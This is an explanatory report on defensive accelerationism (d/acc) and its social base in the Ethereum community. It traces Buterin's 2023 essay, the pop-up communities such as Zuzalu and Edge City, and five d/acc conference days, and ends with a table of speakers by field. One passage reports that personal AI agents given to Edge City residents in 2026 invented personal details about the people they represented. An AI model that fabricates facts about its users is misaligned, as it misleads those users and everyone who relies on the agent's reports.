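# The crypto and Ethereum community as the social base of defensive accelerationism

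## What d/acc proposes and the network it came from

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a proposal about which technologies people should build first. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023. He wants inventors, funders and governments to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that help attackers or concentrate control. The proposal covers pandemics, computer security and the way people settle disputed facts, as well as artificial intelligence. Buterin's reputation comes from cryptocurrency, so it is fair to ask how much of a following the idea has outside the Ethereum world.

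### Ethereum and what its community values

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in agreement, so no single company or state runs it. Buterin and a small team launched Ethereum, a public blockchain with its own currency, ether, in July 2015. Bitcoin lets people send and receive digital cash. According to *What is Ethereum?* on the project's website, Ethereum adds smart contracts, open-source programs that run on the network and let anyone create digital assets or applications without going through a bank or company.

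The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit with Buterin on its board, funds some of Ethereum's development but does not control the network. In its March 2026 Mandate (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), the Foundation lists the properties it will not give up: censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security. Censorship resistance means nobody can selectively block valid uses of the network. Open source means anyone can read the code, copy it and start a rival version. These properties depend on decentralization, which the Foundation tests by asking whether Ethereum would keep working if the Foundation and today's core developers disappeared tomorrow.

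The Mandate came more than two years after d/acc, so it cannot show what Buterin had in mind in 2023, but his essay has its own evidence of the same habits. Computers on the Ethereum network can run any of several competing programs, and a fault in a dominant one would endanger everyone. Buterin describes how the community pressed its members to switch until the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45. He stresses that this happened because people decided they wanted it and coordinated, not through the market alone.

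### The manifesto and the reply

On 16 October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that nearly everything good follows from growth, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to direct technology. He claimed that a six-decade campaign had demoralised society under names including "existential risk" and "tech ethics". He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and he called deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been averted by an AI that was prevented from existing. Andreessen denied that his philosophy was political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

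Two pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, head Andreessen's list of "patron saints". They belong to founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that favours building technology, AI above all, as fast as possible. Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, announced the movement in a May 2022 tweet quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name began as a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI seriously. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos recalled in a group conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). But he argues in earnest in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that life, intelligence and capitalism are one adaptive process that physics favours. On this view, regulators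 understand the process too crudely to steer it, and their rules suppress the variety it depends on, so they should let the market discover what a new technology is for.

Buterin agreed with much of this. He thinks that, by the measures we have, technology's benefits far outweigh its harms, that a decade's delay does great harm, and that American drug regulators are much too slow. He disagrees about the direction of technology, arguing that maximising profit alone does not give societies the technologies they need. His example is the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. He also doubts the e/acc enthusiasm for weapons, because it depends on trusting the leading military power to be on the right side now and in the future.

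Buterin disagrees completely with Andreessen about AI. He regards it as a new type of mind that may overtake the human one, unlike the printing press or the telephone. He takes seriously the possibility that it could exterminate humanity, and he is at least as worried about who would control it. He fears that the tools that let OpenAI serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees might let a political elite of 500 suppress a whole country.

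That November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then backed down when employees threatened to leave. The crypto news outlet Unchained presented Buterin's essay as a response to that fight, whereas Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, took it as an answer to Andreessen. Buterin's opening paragraph supports both readings, since it starts with Andreessen and then treats the OpenAI dispute as part of the same debate. Buterin disliked that five people on the board had made a momentous decision based on secret information. He saw the same flaw in many AI safety proposals, which he thought amounted to "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

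### The principle and the four kinds of defence

In d/acc, Buterin proposes prioritising technologies that make it easier to resist harm over those that make it easier to harm others against their will. Some of these defensive technologies work without the help of any large central power. Developing them first would mean that fewer people die and less gets destroyed. It would also have a political benefit, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a strong protector. His example is Switzerland, where the mountains made invasion hard and so allowed a loose, local form of government to survive.

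Buterin gives the "d" in d/acc several meanings, which are defence, decentralization, democracy and differential, and asks readers to start from defence. "Differential" means choosing which technologies to advance ahead of others. He acknowledges borrowing this idea. Effective altruists had already written about "differential technology development", and researchers at the University of Oxford set out the principle in full in 2022. Buterin adds that protection should not become a reason to centralize.

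Part of the reasoning behind d/acc came from an Ethereum experiment. Buterin had advised Gitcoin Grants, a programme that funds public goods (useful things with no natural business model, such as free software). It uses quadratic funding, which divides a matching fund among projects and rewards the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. In one round, some of the top earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Donors could signal that a project was a public good but not that it was a public bad, so Buterin proposed letting them pay to take money away from a project. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are bad at punishing harm, and that it is often better to build things that protect people from it. Faster vaccines, for instance, leave less reason to police people who spread disease.

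He sorts defensive technology by where the attack happens, and divides the physical world into large and microscopic scales. At the large scale, he cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as the Starlink satellite service that kept Ukraine online during the war. The microscopic scale is biological defence, which includes an open-source vaccine that local factories can make and people can take as a nose spray.

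Buterin divides digital defence into two kinds, depending on whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Where they can, he calls it cyber defence. One of his examples is Zupass, an application that came out of Zuzalu, the temporary community he had started in Montenegro earlier that year. Zupass uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a fact without revealing anything else, so a person can prove she holds a ticket to an Ethereum conference without revealing who she is. Where people disagree about who is in the wrong, as with misinformation, he calls it information defence. His favourite example is Community Notes on Twitter, which attaches corrections to posts and picks the ones that users from across the political spectrum approve, rather than the most popular ones.

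Buterin concedes that he is "shoehorning" some tools for reaching agreement into the category of defence, and that many technologies can serve either offence or defence. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, developed this objection in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), written two days after the essay. He noted that a vaccine seems purely defensive, but one group can withhold it from another. He also imagined a discovery so destructive and so easy to use that only ignorance of it could keep people safe, and he did not see what d/acc offers against that.

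Nielsen's question about money is more damaging in practice. Buterin tells developers to build profitable things, but to choose them carefully. Nielsen replied that safety and security are often public goods, which markets undersupply, and that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He asked how the market would have to change and found no answer in Buterin's essay. Until there is one, much of d/acc depends on willing funders, so who they are matters more than it would if sales could support the work.

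None of Buterin's four kinds of defence deals directly with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which he calls the elephant in the room. He distrusts the plan for one international body to build it, because he doubts that people would trust such a body. He also distrusts the opposite plan, in which many rival AIs hold each other in check, partly because keeping Ethereum decentralized had taken so much deliberate effort. He prefers tools that enlarge human thinking, leading eventually to brain-computer interfaces, with a security-minded open-source movement in the lead. This was a direction for research that gave legislators in 2023 little to act on, and Buterin returned to that gap in a follow-up essay in January 2025.

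### The people around the essay

The social base of d/acc means the people who organise and attend events under that label, pay for work under it, and use the word for what they do. It excludes people who only admire the essay or hold similar views under another name. On the day the essay was published, d/acc could hardly have had a social base, but it did have first readers. Buterin thanked eight of them by name at the top of the page, along with the "Balvi volunteers" and unnamed others.

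Crypto is the most common background among the eight. Juan Benet founded Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin storage network, and Karl Floersch co-founded Optimism, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Vincent Weisser came from "decentralized science", which uses crypto tools to pay for research. Morgan Beller, an investor at the venture firm NFX, had helped start Libra, Facebook's abandoned cryptocurrency. She was also a friend of Buterin's, and when she introduced him on the NFX podcast, she said the two had walked three continents together and promised a conversation with no crypto.

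Two others came from AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is one of the field's main private donors. The remaining two fit neither group neatly. Eli Dourado is an economist who writes about growth and regulation, and Sriram Krishnan was then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Buterin was answering.

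Balvi, a fund for research on Covid and other airborne diseases, began in 2021 with a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. Its money therefore came from crypto, even though its volunteers might look like a third constituency, from public health.

The acknowledgments are thin evidence of agreement, since people who read a draft may have objected to it. Soares, for example, belongs to a school that wants AI development to stop, a position far from support for brain-computer interfaces. But two AI safety people saw d/acc before the public did, so their field did not discover it late, after it had grown up among crypto enthusiasts. D/acc also did not start as an AI safety idea that crypto later adopted, since half of the named readers had built or backed crypto projects and Buterin drew many of his examples from Ethereum.

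He also wrote with that audience in mind. Near the end he explains why d/acc should suit several groups, including libertarians, public health advocates and e/acc supporters. He tells e/acc supporters that d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc, and he offers it to blockchain advocates as a more modern story than the old one about hyperinflation and banks. Unchained remarked that it was not hard to see d/acc as a rebranding of the Ethereum community's left-wing libertarianism. That reading leaves out d/acc's debt to effective altruism, but it explains why people in the Ethereum community needed so little persuading.

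The same closeness weakens one of Buterin's arguments. He polled people on three platforms about whether they would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. A majority chose to wait in all nine versions, which he thought anyone planning to regulate AI should note. But Nielsen pointed out that people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run money, so they naturally dislike central control. The polls therefore reflect his followers' views more than the public's.

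People on the AI side remained interested after Buterin published "My techno-optimism". 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, later had him on its podcast, where the host, Rob Wiblin, said he particularly liked the essay. Wiblin and Buterin had last spoken in 2019, four years before d/acc had a name.

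## Temporary communities that carried the idea

On 25 March 2023, eight months before he published the d/acc essay, Buterin brought about two hundred people to a seaside resort in Montenegro for a two-month stay he named Zuzalu. It was a pop-up community, a temporary settlement where people live and work together for anything from a week to about two months. According to Gitcoin's *Zuzalu and Pop-Up Cities* (2026), around twenty groups ran similar villages within the next eighteen months. Several later included d/acc in their programmes, which are some of the best evidence of who gathered around the label in person.

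### Zuzalu, before the label

Ethereum's developers are spread across Berlin, Romania, Australia and elsewhere, and they meet at week-long conferences that draw thousands of people. In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) wrote that a week is long enough for chance meetings but too short for deep connections. Programmers also run hacker houses, which can last for years but hold only ten or twenty people. Buterin wanted something in between. He had also been reading about network states, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea that online communities can settle in physical places, and he thought the discussion had stayed theoretical for too long.

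A team of four started work in January. They lowered the price of an expensive resort by renting a hundred apartments at once, out of season. To find guests, they asked about a dozen people to invite others, and they circulated an application form among Ethereum developers, longevity and biotech researchers, and European rationalists, who belong to a movement devoted to clearer reasoning and often worry about AI. The writer Venkatesh Rao, who joined two of the later pop-ups, says that Buterin funded Zuzalu. Subsidies let in people who could not otherwise have afforded to come, though Buterin conceded that his guests "were still quite elite in terms of their social connections".

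The organisers planned little of the content. They equipped a meeting room, put up a web page where any resident could book it, and arranged a breakfast loosely based on the diet of Bryan Johnson, a longevity enthusiast. Residents added talks, cold plunges and eventually karaoke. VitaDAO, a group that uses crypto to fund longevity research, helped organise a two-day conference on subjects such as cellular reprogramming.

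Buterin (2025), in *Let a thousand societies bloom*, remembered the mix as Ethereum, longevity, rationalism and AI. In an earlier account, he was more candid about the proportions, writing that other communities were present and enjoyed themselves but that Ethereum was "a clear forerunner". The network that would carry d/acc already leaned heavily towards Ethereum when Buterin introduced the label, so d/acc cannot have caused the imbalance.

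Podcasts helped spread Zuzalu's influence beyond the resort. Mark Lutter interviewed Buterin on site for a series on the Charter Cities Institute's podcast, and the crypto show Bankless opened an eight-part series with *Vitalik Buterin Discusses The 2-Month Zuzalu Experiment* (2023).

The second gathering, ZuConnect, ran in Istanbul from 29 October to 11 November 2023, alongside Devconnect, one of the Ethereum Foundation's two main events. According to Gitcoin, it had about 300 full-time residents and more than 100 part-time visitors. It ended sixteen days before Buterin published the d/acc essay. Afterwards he advised the community to decentralise so that attendees could start their own pop-ups, and two rounds of grants in 2024 helped some of them do so.

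### How Edge City works

Edge City became the most active successor. Janine Leger, who had helped build both Zuzalu and ZuConnect, founded it with Timour Kosters, who had spent a decade building and investing in start-ups. By 2025, according to Network School's *Edge City* profile, it had run seven pop-up villages, hosted more than 11,000 participants and given out over $1 million in grants. The number of participants is a weak measure of commitment, because most people do not stay long.

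Edge Esmeralda, the first California village, took place in June 2024 in Healdsburg. Devon Zuegel, who describes Healdsburg as a town of 11,000 people, organised the village with Edge City. She wanted to test ideas for a permanent town nearby. Kosters, in *Case Study*, counted 1,300 people over the month, about 200 of whom stayed throughout. Tickets and partnerships covered the costs. Participants ran more than 93 percent of the sessions and announced them on a shared calendar that anyone could add to.

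That calendar is a large part of why pop-ups are good at spreading ideas. Nobody has to persuade a programme committee that a subject matters. Speakers also tend to stay for days or weeks after their talks, so interested listeners can find them at dinner and ask for a second session. Kosters gives an example from his own month, when a workshop on building community spaces led to long conversations with the editors of the newsletter Supernuclear, which led to the essay in which he describes it. He is promoting his own event, but this is a plausible account of how a new word gets from one group to another.

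Participants carry tools as well as ideas from one event to the next. At Zuzalu, the research group 0xPARC built Zupass, the privacy-preserving pass that Buterin later cited as an example of cyber defence, and improved it while residents were using it. ZuConnect's organisers used it for tickets and polls, and the *SEA Community Hub Proposal* notes that Devcon, the Ethereum Foundation's largest conference, had adopted it by 2024. Some participants also leave with money, including one who writes as fazexpoint and left an Edge City gathering in 2026 with "9k in initial funding" and a rebuilt website.

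Two of the eight readers Buterin thanked in the d/acc essay also appeared at Edge City in 2024. Eli Dourado ran a weekend on robotics, aerospace and energy at Healdsburg with Ben Reinhardt, and the organisers billed Juan Benet for the third week of the autumn village in Thailand. Neither appeared under the d/acc label, and a participant could easily have met both without hearing of d/acc.

### The d/acc week in Chiang Mai

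In the autumn of 2024 Buterin's followers and their friends gathered in Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand, because Devcon was due to open in Bangkok on 12 November. They ran several pop-ups at once. Buterin later recalled five to ten, each with 30 to 300 people. The Zuzalu community's own slides, *Town Hall + ETH 10yr anniversary* (2025), give eight, and the organisers of *PopUp Fest*, a joint festival on 8 and 9 November, expected more than twelve. The counts probably differ because people defined a pop-up differently. Rao saw people wearing several wristbands, one for each community they had joined, and others with no wristband wandering in and out. He guessed that most locals were unaware of anything unusual.

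The largest of these communities with available figures was Edge City Lanna, which ran from 10 October to 10 November. Chiang Mai Citylife, a local magazine, expected over 600 people and reported that the Ethereum Foundation was funding the event. Edge City's *Programming Preview* scheduled longevity and biotech for the first week, new cities for the second, and neurotechnology and AI for the third. The fourth week covered d/acc, crypto payments and rollups, which are networks that process Ethereum transactions more cheaply. Its named participants included Buterin, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation and Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's core developers. The decision to group d/acc with blockchain engineering rather than AI may have had more to do with when Buterin could come than with any theory of where d/acc belongs, but people who attended only the AI week would have missed the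 d/acc programme.

The d/acc event itself, from 4 to 8 November, was a five-day unconference, a meeting whose participants supply most of the content. It grew out of a plan for a "d/acc week", but the organisers renamed it Alt+'24, after the keyboard code for an upward arrow. They kept the official programme thin on purpose and rented a shared house for evening discussions. Each day had one theme:

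1. vision
2. identity
3. neurotech
4. bio-defence
5. alignment

Most of these match something in Buterin's essay. Bio-defence is one of his four kinds of defence, identity covers tools like Zupass, and neurotechnology reflects his hope for brain-computer interfaces. The last day, on alignment, may have been about making AI systems pursue what people intend, which is the usual meaning, or about agreement among the participants, since the organisers planned to end the week with presentations and an open conversation about its results. Resilient infrastructure and the handling of disputed information, both prominent in the essay, had no day of their own.

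Six speakers had confirmed when the organisers drew up their list. One was Buterin, whom the organisers also credited as co-creator. Tomasz Stanczak ran Nethermind, a company that writes one of the programs on which Ethereum runs. A speaker using the name Cheeky Gorilla worked on operations for Protocol Guild, which channels money to Ethereum's core developers. Kitty Jenny was a director at Rarimo, a blockchain identity project. Puja Ohlhaver came from the Plurality Institute, whose researchers study cooperation across social differences. The organisers gave no affiliation for Tristan Roberts. Nobody on the list came from an AI safety organisation, a public health body or a government, although two of the five days concerned biology and, probably, AI safety. The list is evidence of whom the organisers could attract by that date, but not of how many people attended or what they did next.

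The timing suited Ethereum people especially well. In October the Ethereum Foundation had asked organisers to hold their side events before or after Devcon, and said it would not list any that clashed. A developer could therefore spend a week on d/acc, go to the festival, and be in Bangkok on the 12th. Rao, who was in Chiang Mai to help run a separate simulation and took part in nothing else there, was due to host a session at Devcon the following week. Edge City's founders also went on to Devcon, where they gave a workshop with Nicole Sun and DC Posch. Its title, *Building Pop-up Villages that Accelerate Real World Crypto Adoption* (2024), suggests how they promoted pop-ups to that audience.

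It suited newcomers less well. Kosters had noticed at Healdsburg that people who arrived in the fourth week felt others had already set the mood and did not know how to join in. The d/acc week at Chiang Mai was also in the fourth week. It lasted only five days, and Buterin's main argument for pop-ups is that a week is a break from your life, while two months is your life. By that standard, the d/acc week was closer to a conference than to Zuzalu.

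### Who used the word

Edge City kept d/acc in its programme as a minor theme. *Nodes Digest #17*, from NS Nodes' newsletter about new communities of this kind, lists d/acc among the subjects for the second week of Edge Esmeralda in June 2026, after AI, governance, hard technology and privacy. ZuCity Japan, which has bought houses in the mountain town of Komoro, made d/acc one of four tracks in its pop-up of September and October 2026. Its reach was small, as the organisers had received 42 visitors in 2025 and hoped to reach 200 to 300 year-round residents.

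A team in Recife proposed a pop-up for October 2025 that would "enable d/acc emergence in Brazil" and work with the municipality's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Of all the pop-up projects that used the term d/acc, this was the most ambitious and came closest to public policy. In its slides from spring 2025, the team also noted a worry about the municipality and timing.

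Other communities shared people and some interests with d/acc but did not use the name. Zuzalu and ZuConnect predated it, and Vitalia, in Honduras, focused on longevity. muShanghai, a four-week event that ended in June 2026, may be the most instructive case. According to NS Nodes' *Nodes Digest #15*, its organisers chose 800 people from more than 2,000 applicants and brought in engineers from the Chinese AI companies Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. The programme covered AI, biotech, robotics, and culture and gaming. NS Nodes mentions no d/acc track, but few pop-ups have probably given so many working AI engineers a chance to encounter the idea.

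Even within the Ethereum community, people could promote d/acc's values without using the name. UETH and Geode Labs' *Pop-X Berlin* invited Ethereum builders and AI safety researchers to an evening on censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security. Those are the four properties in the Ethereum Foundation's Mandate, and much of d/acc would follow from them, but the organisers did not use Buterin's term. Buterin has linked d/acc to temporary communities only loosely. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* he observes in passing that three mistaken approaches to culture correspond to the corners of a "d/acc triangle". He defines the Zuzalu communities by an "Ethereum canon" of open source, freedom, decentralization and goodwill towards humanity.

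In these cases the label refers to a week, a track or a topic, and in Recife to a goal. None of the communities that carried it from place to place adopted it as their identity, and people who joined them for other reasons may or may not have picked it up.

### The criticism, and the move to permanent spaces

Buterin has made some of the sharpest criticisms of pop-ups. He argues that short-term rentals cost more than long ones, that organisers negotiate badly in unfamiliar places, and that "Edge City is not cheap to attend". ZuCity Japan charged $1,200 for a full month in 2026, while Valley of the Commons, an Austrian pop-up, started at €120 a week. Some people would also have to leave a job or family for a month to attend.

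Admission is the other barrier. Guests at the first Zuzalu came mostly through people who already knew the organisers, and Gitcoin acknowledges that this made the community look exclusive. Later pop-ups moved to open applications, but people with connections still had shortcuts. In 2026, for example, subscribers to Supernuclear could skip Edge Esmeralda's application and pay 20 percent less. Edge City does attract a wider range of people. Edge Esmeralda's organisers counted more than 850 residents from 66 countries in 2025, including over 80 children and families, whereas Zuzalu had hardly any children. These figures do not show, however, whether the residents all belonged to the same few professional networks.

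Local people have also found it hard to join. Researchers at Polis Labs studied Edge City Patagonia, held in the Argentine town of San Martín de los Andes in October and November 2025, shortly before Devconnect in Buenos Aires. According to NS Nodes' summary of their work, residents could not understand the event from its publicity, and a shared dinner or an easy first visit helped them far more.

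Few organisers keep track of what happens afterwards, so it has been harder to tell whether anything lasts. Gitcoin credits Zuzalu and its successors with "hundreds" of projects, companies and funds within a year, but names only a handful and says the main record is blog posts, retrospectives and press coverage. Its best example is Zupass, which outlived Zuzalu because 0xPARC's foundation paid three developers to work on it full time.

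In 2026 the Pop-up City Research Initiative produced the first systematic study of these communities, mapping 107 of them. Before publication, Zuletter, a newsletter for Zuzalu communities, had reported 71 interviews across 48 pop-ups and organisations. According to NS Nodes' *Nodes Digest #25*, the researchers found that pop-ups owe their reputation to outcomes they rarely record. Rich patrons keep the best-known programmes running and gain control of them by doing so, and founders take charge again whenever someone has to accept legal liability. The researchers also found that lessons spread more reliably through organisers than through tools or written guides. Their sample leaned towards Western participants whose passports let them travel easily, but the finding about organisers still fits the history of d/acc in these communities, where Leger and Buterin appear repeatedly.

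Edge City has begun to publish its failures as well as its successes. In 2026 it gave 239 personal AI agents to residents of a four-week village. The agents considered 9,688 possible introductions between residents, who accepted 147 of them. The agents also ran simulations of how to spend a $10,000 community fund. Some invented personal details about the people they represented, and none had the authority to carry out a recommendation.

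Organisers' broader reply to the charge of impermanence is that a pop-up is a trial. Kosters argues that it lets people find out what works before they commit to a town, down to whether a community should share breakfast or dinner. Buterin thinks the trials have gone on long enough. He noticed pop-ups getting shorter, smaller and more generic, until they were little more than extra conferences, and he began urging the communities to set up permanent homes. He names several, including Frontier Tower in San Francisco and the two Chiang Mai sites of a group called 4seas, but fears that such places will turn into "glorified coworkingspaces".

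Frontier Tower is a good test of that fear. It occupies a sixteen-storey 1908 building on Market Street, where its founders gave separate floors to communities including AI, biotech, longevity, the arts and Ethereum. NS Nodes records that programming began in February 2025, that Buterin hosted a panel there on futurist cities the next month, and that a six-week pop-up followed that summer. Membership passed 450 by the autumn. It initially cost between $120 and $190 a month, far less than a month in Komoro, but did not include accommodation. The Zuzalu network held its online and in-person town halls there, which made the building a venue for people involved in d/acc. Frontier Tower's first-anniversary page, *Frontier Day*, advertised "a self-governed vertical village" and did not mention d/acc among the tower's fields.

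David Casey's 2026 study followed six communities on six of the floors, each with seed money and complete freedom to choose how to govern itself. NS Nodes reports that all six ended up concentrating authority, three of them under a single benevolent dictator. None chose quadratic funding or any blockchain-based mechanism, even though the building houses Ethereum's first permanent community hub in the United States. "It was designed to run on Ethereum," Casey wrote. "It mostly ran on WhatsApp." A floor with an existing council held 78 sessions, while a floor that left matters to its non-profit held one.

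A similar dispute involved the whole building. The news story *Inside the S.F. tower where biotech hackers and AI founders are trying to build our future* reported that several floors stood empty in 2026 while their leaders argued with the founders over who controlled the project and who would profit from it. The founders had earlier spoken of co-ownership. When the radio reporter Arlen Levy (2026) toured the building in October for *Inside Frontier Tower, the complicated story of SF's "vertical innovation village"*, new members were still enrolling as "citizens", and the head of partnerships called the place a cross between WeWork, Soho House, Burning Man and Zuzalu. Levy described one floor as a co-working space "in slight disrepair", where people at laptops looked irritated to see visitors.

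## Conference days under the label and who took part

Pop-up communities hosted a d/acc week in Chiang Mai and occasional d/acc tracks. The topic got more time at the d/acc days, which are one-day programmes of short talks, usually held alongside an Ethereum conference. Buterin and a changing set of helpers ran five of them between November 2024 and November 2025, in Bangkok, Berkeley, Taipei, Singapore and Buenos Aires. They published an agenda each time, so it is possible to count how many speakers worked in crypto and how many came from other fields.

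### From Bangkok to Buenos Aires

The series began with d/acc Discovery Day on 14 November 2024, the third day of Devcon in Bangkok and six days after the d/acc week in Chiang Mai ended. According to Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day*, Buterin organised it with Vincent Weisser and two others identified only as Tim and Juan. They hoped to draw policymakers as well as technologists and researchers, but entry came with a Devcon ticket, which few policymakers were likely to buy.

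The d/acc event was outside Devcon's main programme. It was one of the conference's "community-led sessions", small events that take over one room for half a day or a day. On the schedule for the 14th, the makers of MUD, a toolkit for blockchain games, also had a community-led session, as did a hacking contest. The main stages had talks about Ethereum's own engineering.

Buterin and Eli Dourado opened with half an hour on d/acc in general. Six speakers then spent fifty minutes on the brain and ageing, including whole brain emulation (reproducing a brain's workings in a computer) and a technical plan for ending ageing.

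The next hour was mostly about identity. A service that gives each person one vote or one payment has to detect bots and people with several accounts, ideally without building a register of everybody. Remco Bloemen presented the approach of the crypto project Worldcoin, which uses biometric checks. A speaker named Lasha proposed using the passports people already hold, with a zero-knowledge proof to hide the details. Both then joined a panel with Buterin. The talks before lunch covered public epistemics, the ways a society works out what is true, which Buterin had treated as information defence in his essay. Jay Baxter explained Community Notes. The economist Robin Hanson spoke on futarchy, his proposal that people vote on what they want and let betting markets predict which policy would achieve it.

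Biology filled the two hours after lunch, the longest block of the day. The molecular biologist Alina Chan spoke about the problems of leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists, and the epidemiologist Raina MacIntyre spoke about the risk of unnatural pandemics. Other speakers covered clean air, open-source testing and vaccines for poorer countries. None of these people had an obvious reason to attend an Ethereum conference. The Bangkok day drew more widely on biology than the week in Chiang Mai did.

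The day had only four short talks about AI, lasting 33 minutes altogether. Two were about decentralised AI, and one was about AI agents in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In the fourth, Patrick Mineault spoke for eight minutes about what neuroscience could contribute to AI safety. The evening ended with a half-hour discussion between Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, available to watch as Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

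Dourado, Weisser and Juan Benet, three of the eight people who read Buterin's essay in draft, took part in Bangkok. The two draft readers from AI safety, Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, did not, and neither appeared on the four later agendas.

Four months later, on 13 March 2025, the series moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as part of Ethereum San Francisco Week, a set of events around the Bay Area. Berkeley RDI, a university centre that works on blockchains and on responsible and decentralised AI, co-hosted it. People signed up through the events site Luma, so they did not need a conference ticket. According to Crypto Events' *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025), the organisers wanted to expand the movement and build alliances, and they gave much of the first hour to speakers from other movements. Allison Duettmann connected d/acc to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports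 ambitious technologies. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, called his talk "d/acc: The first 150 years".

In the health talks that followed, Rohan Dixit proposed a way to fund trials for "unloved" diseases. Nielsen had objected that markets undersupply protection, and this proposal offers a way to pay for some of it. In the afternoon Colin Megill presented pol.is, software that maps where a large group agrees, and Tim Ansell explained how to get a home-made chip design into a factory. AI then had a full hour. Dawn Song of Berkeley RDI spent half of it with Buterin on responsible, decentralised AI, which suggests that AI got more time than in Bangkok because of the co-host.

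The blogger sinclairchen described attending in *the d/acc conference was great*. Sinclairchen had a matchmaking site and came because open-source tools seemed useful for running it without ruling it "from on high". In the lobby, people were demonstrating a passive Covid detector and several machines for making chips at home, and one of them let the blogger carve a microchip with a beam microscope. The blogger thought the best talk was by Openwater, whose open-source device uses infrared light and ultrasound to image the brain and had treated cancer in mice and depression in a group of twenty people. The blogger enjoyed the day for the hardware and the people, and barely mentions cryptocurrency. One visitor cannot represent the whole audience, but d/acc attracted this one for reasons other than crypto.

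The next d/acc Day, as the organisers called these events, was at ETHTaipei, an Ethereum conference in Taiwan. The host approved each registration and gave the address only to people who had registered. Each speaker had 15 minutes, and the organisers published no titles. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and by then its cyber ambassador-at-large, spoke straight after Buterin, together with Gisele Chou, a co-writer of the Plurality project on technology and cooperation. Hsiao-Wei Wang, co-executive director of the Ethereum Foundation, also took part, as did people from Taiwan's civic-technology and open-source groups. None of the speakers who gave an affiliation worked for an AI company.

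The Singapore day took place on 30 September 2025 at the ArtScience Museum. The organisers asked people to register and advertised no host conference. Two of the speakers that d/acc Day (2025) announced worked for public bodies. Gabriel Chua of GovTech, the government's technology agency, had a ten-minute slot on open-source AI safety, and Brandon Ong of AI Singapore, the national AI programme, presented its Sealion language models. Several others had no evident connection with AI or crypto. Bjorn Low came from an urban farm, Saad Chinoy from a workshop that prints devices for disabled people, and Bing Wen from the fact-checking service CheckMate. Buterin spoke twice, the second time about open silicon (chips whose designs anyone can inspect).

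The Buenos Aires day took place on 19 November 2025 on one of the Devconnect stages at the La Rural exhibition ground, and required a Devconnect ticket. According to d/acc Day (2025), Buterin introduced d/acc, the host explained the day, and Julian Zawistowski talked about the grants platform Octant. Almost everything else until lunch was about secure hardware and private computing.

Much of that morning concerned trusted execution environments (TEEs), sealed areas of a processor that run programs so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what happens inside. Users still have to trust the manufacturer. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, a company that researches how Ethereum transactions get ordered, presented an initiative for "trustless" TEEs, which would remove that need. Afonso Tinoco explained oblivious RAM, which stops an observer from learning about a program by watching which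 parts of the memory it reads. In Bangkok, the only talk on hardware security had been a ten-minute one, also by Kilbourn.

The afternoon sessions covered long Covid, clean air, farming, food waste and an innovation programme in Bhutan. A Taiwanese speaker, mashbean, recommended a slow "Fabian" approach to d/acc. The organisers had to reassure visitors that a common thread connected "what superficially looks like disparate topics". Until Singapore they had summarised d/acc as decentralization, defence and democracy, but in Buenos Aires they replaced democracy with "democratized access". Access to tools is a narrower goal than democracy, though it suits a programme about phones, chips and air monitors.

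### Counting the speakers

The agendas name 110 people besides Buterin, who opened all or nearly all of the five days and held twelve slots across them. Seventeen of the 110 spoke on more than one day, bringing the total to 129 appearances. The table groups people by their organisation where an organiser listed one, and otherwise by the subject of their talk.

| Field | Bangkok | Berkeley | Taipei | Singapore | Buenos Aires | Total |
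|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 14 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 36 |
| Health and biology | 12 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 26 |
| Civic technology | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Hardware | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| AI development | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| AI safety or AI policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| Total | 38 | 26 | 19 | 21 | 25 | 129 |

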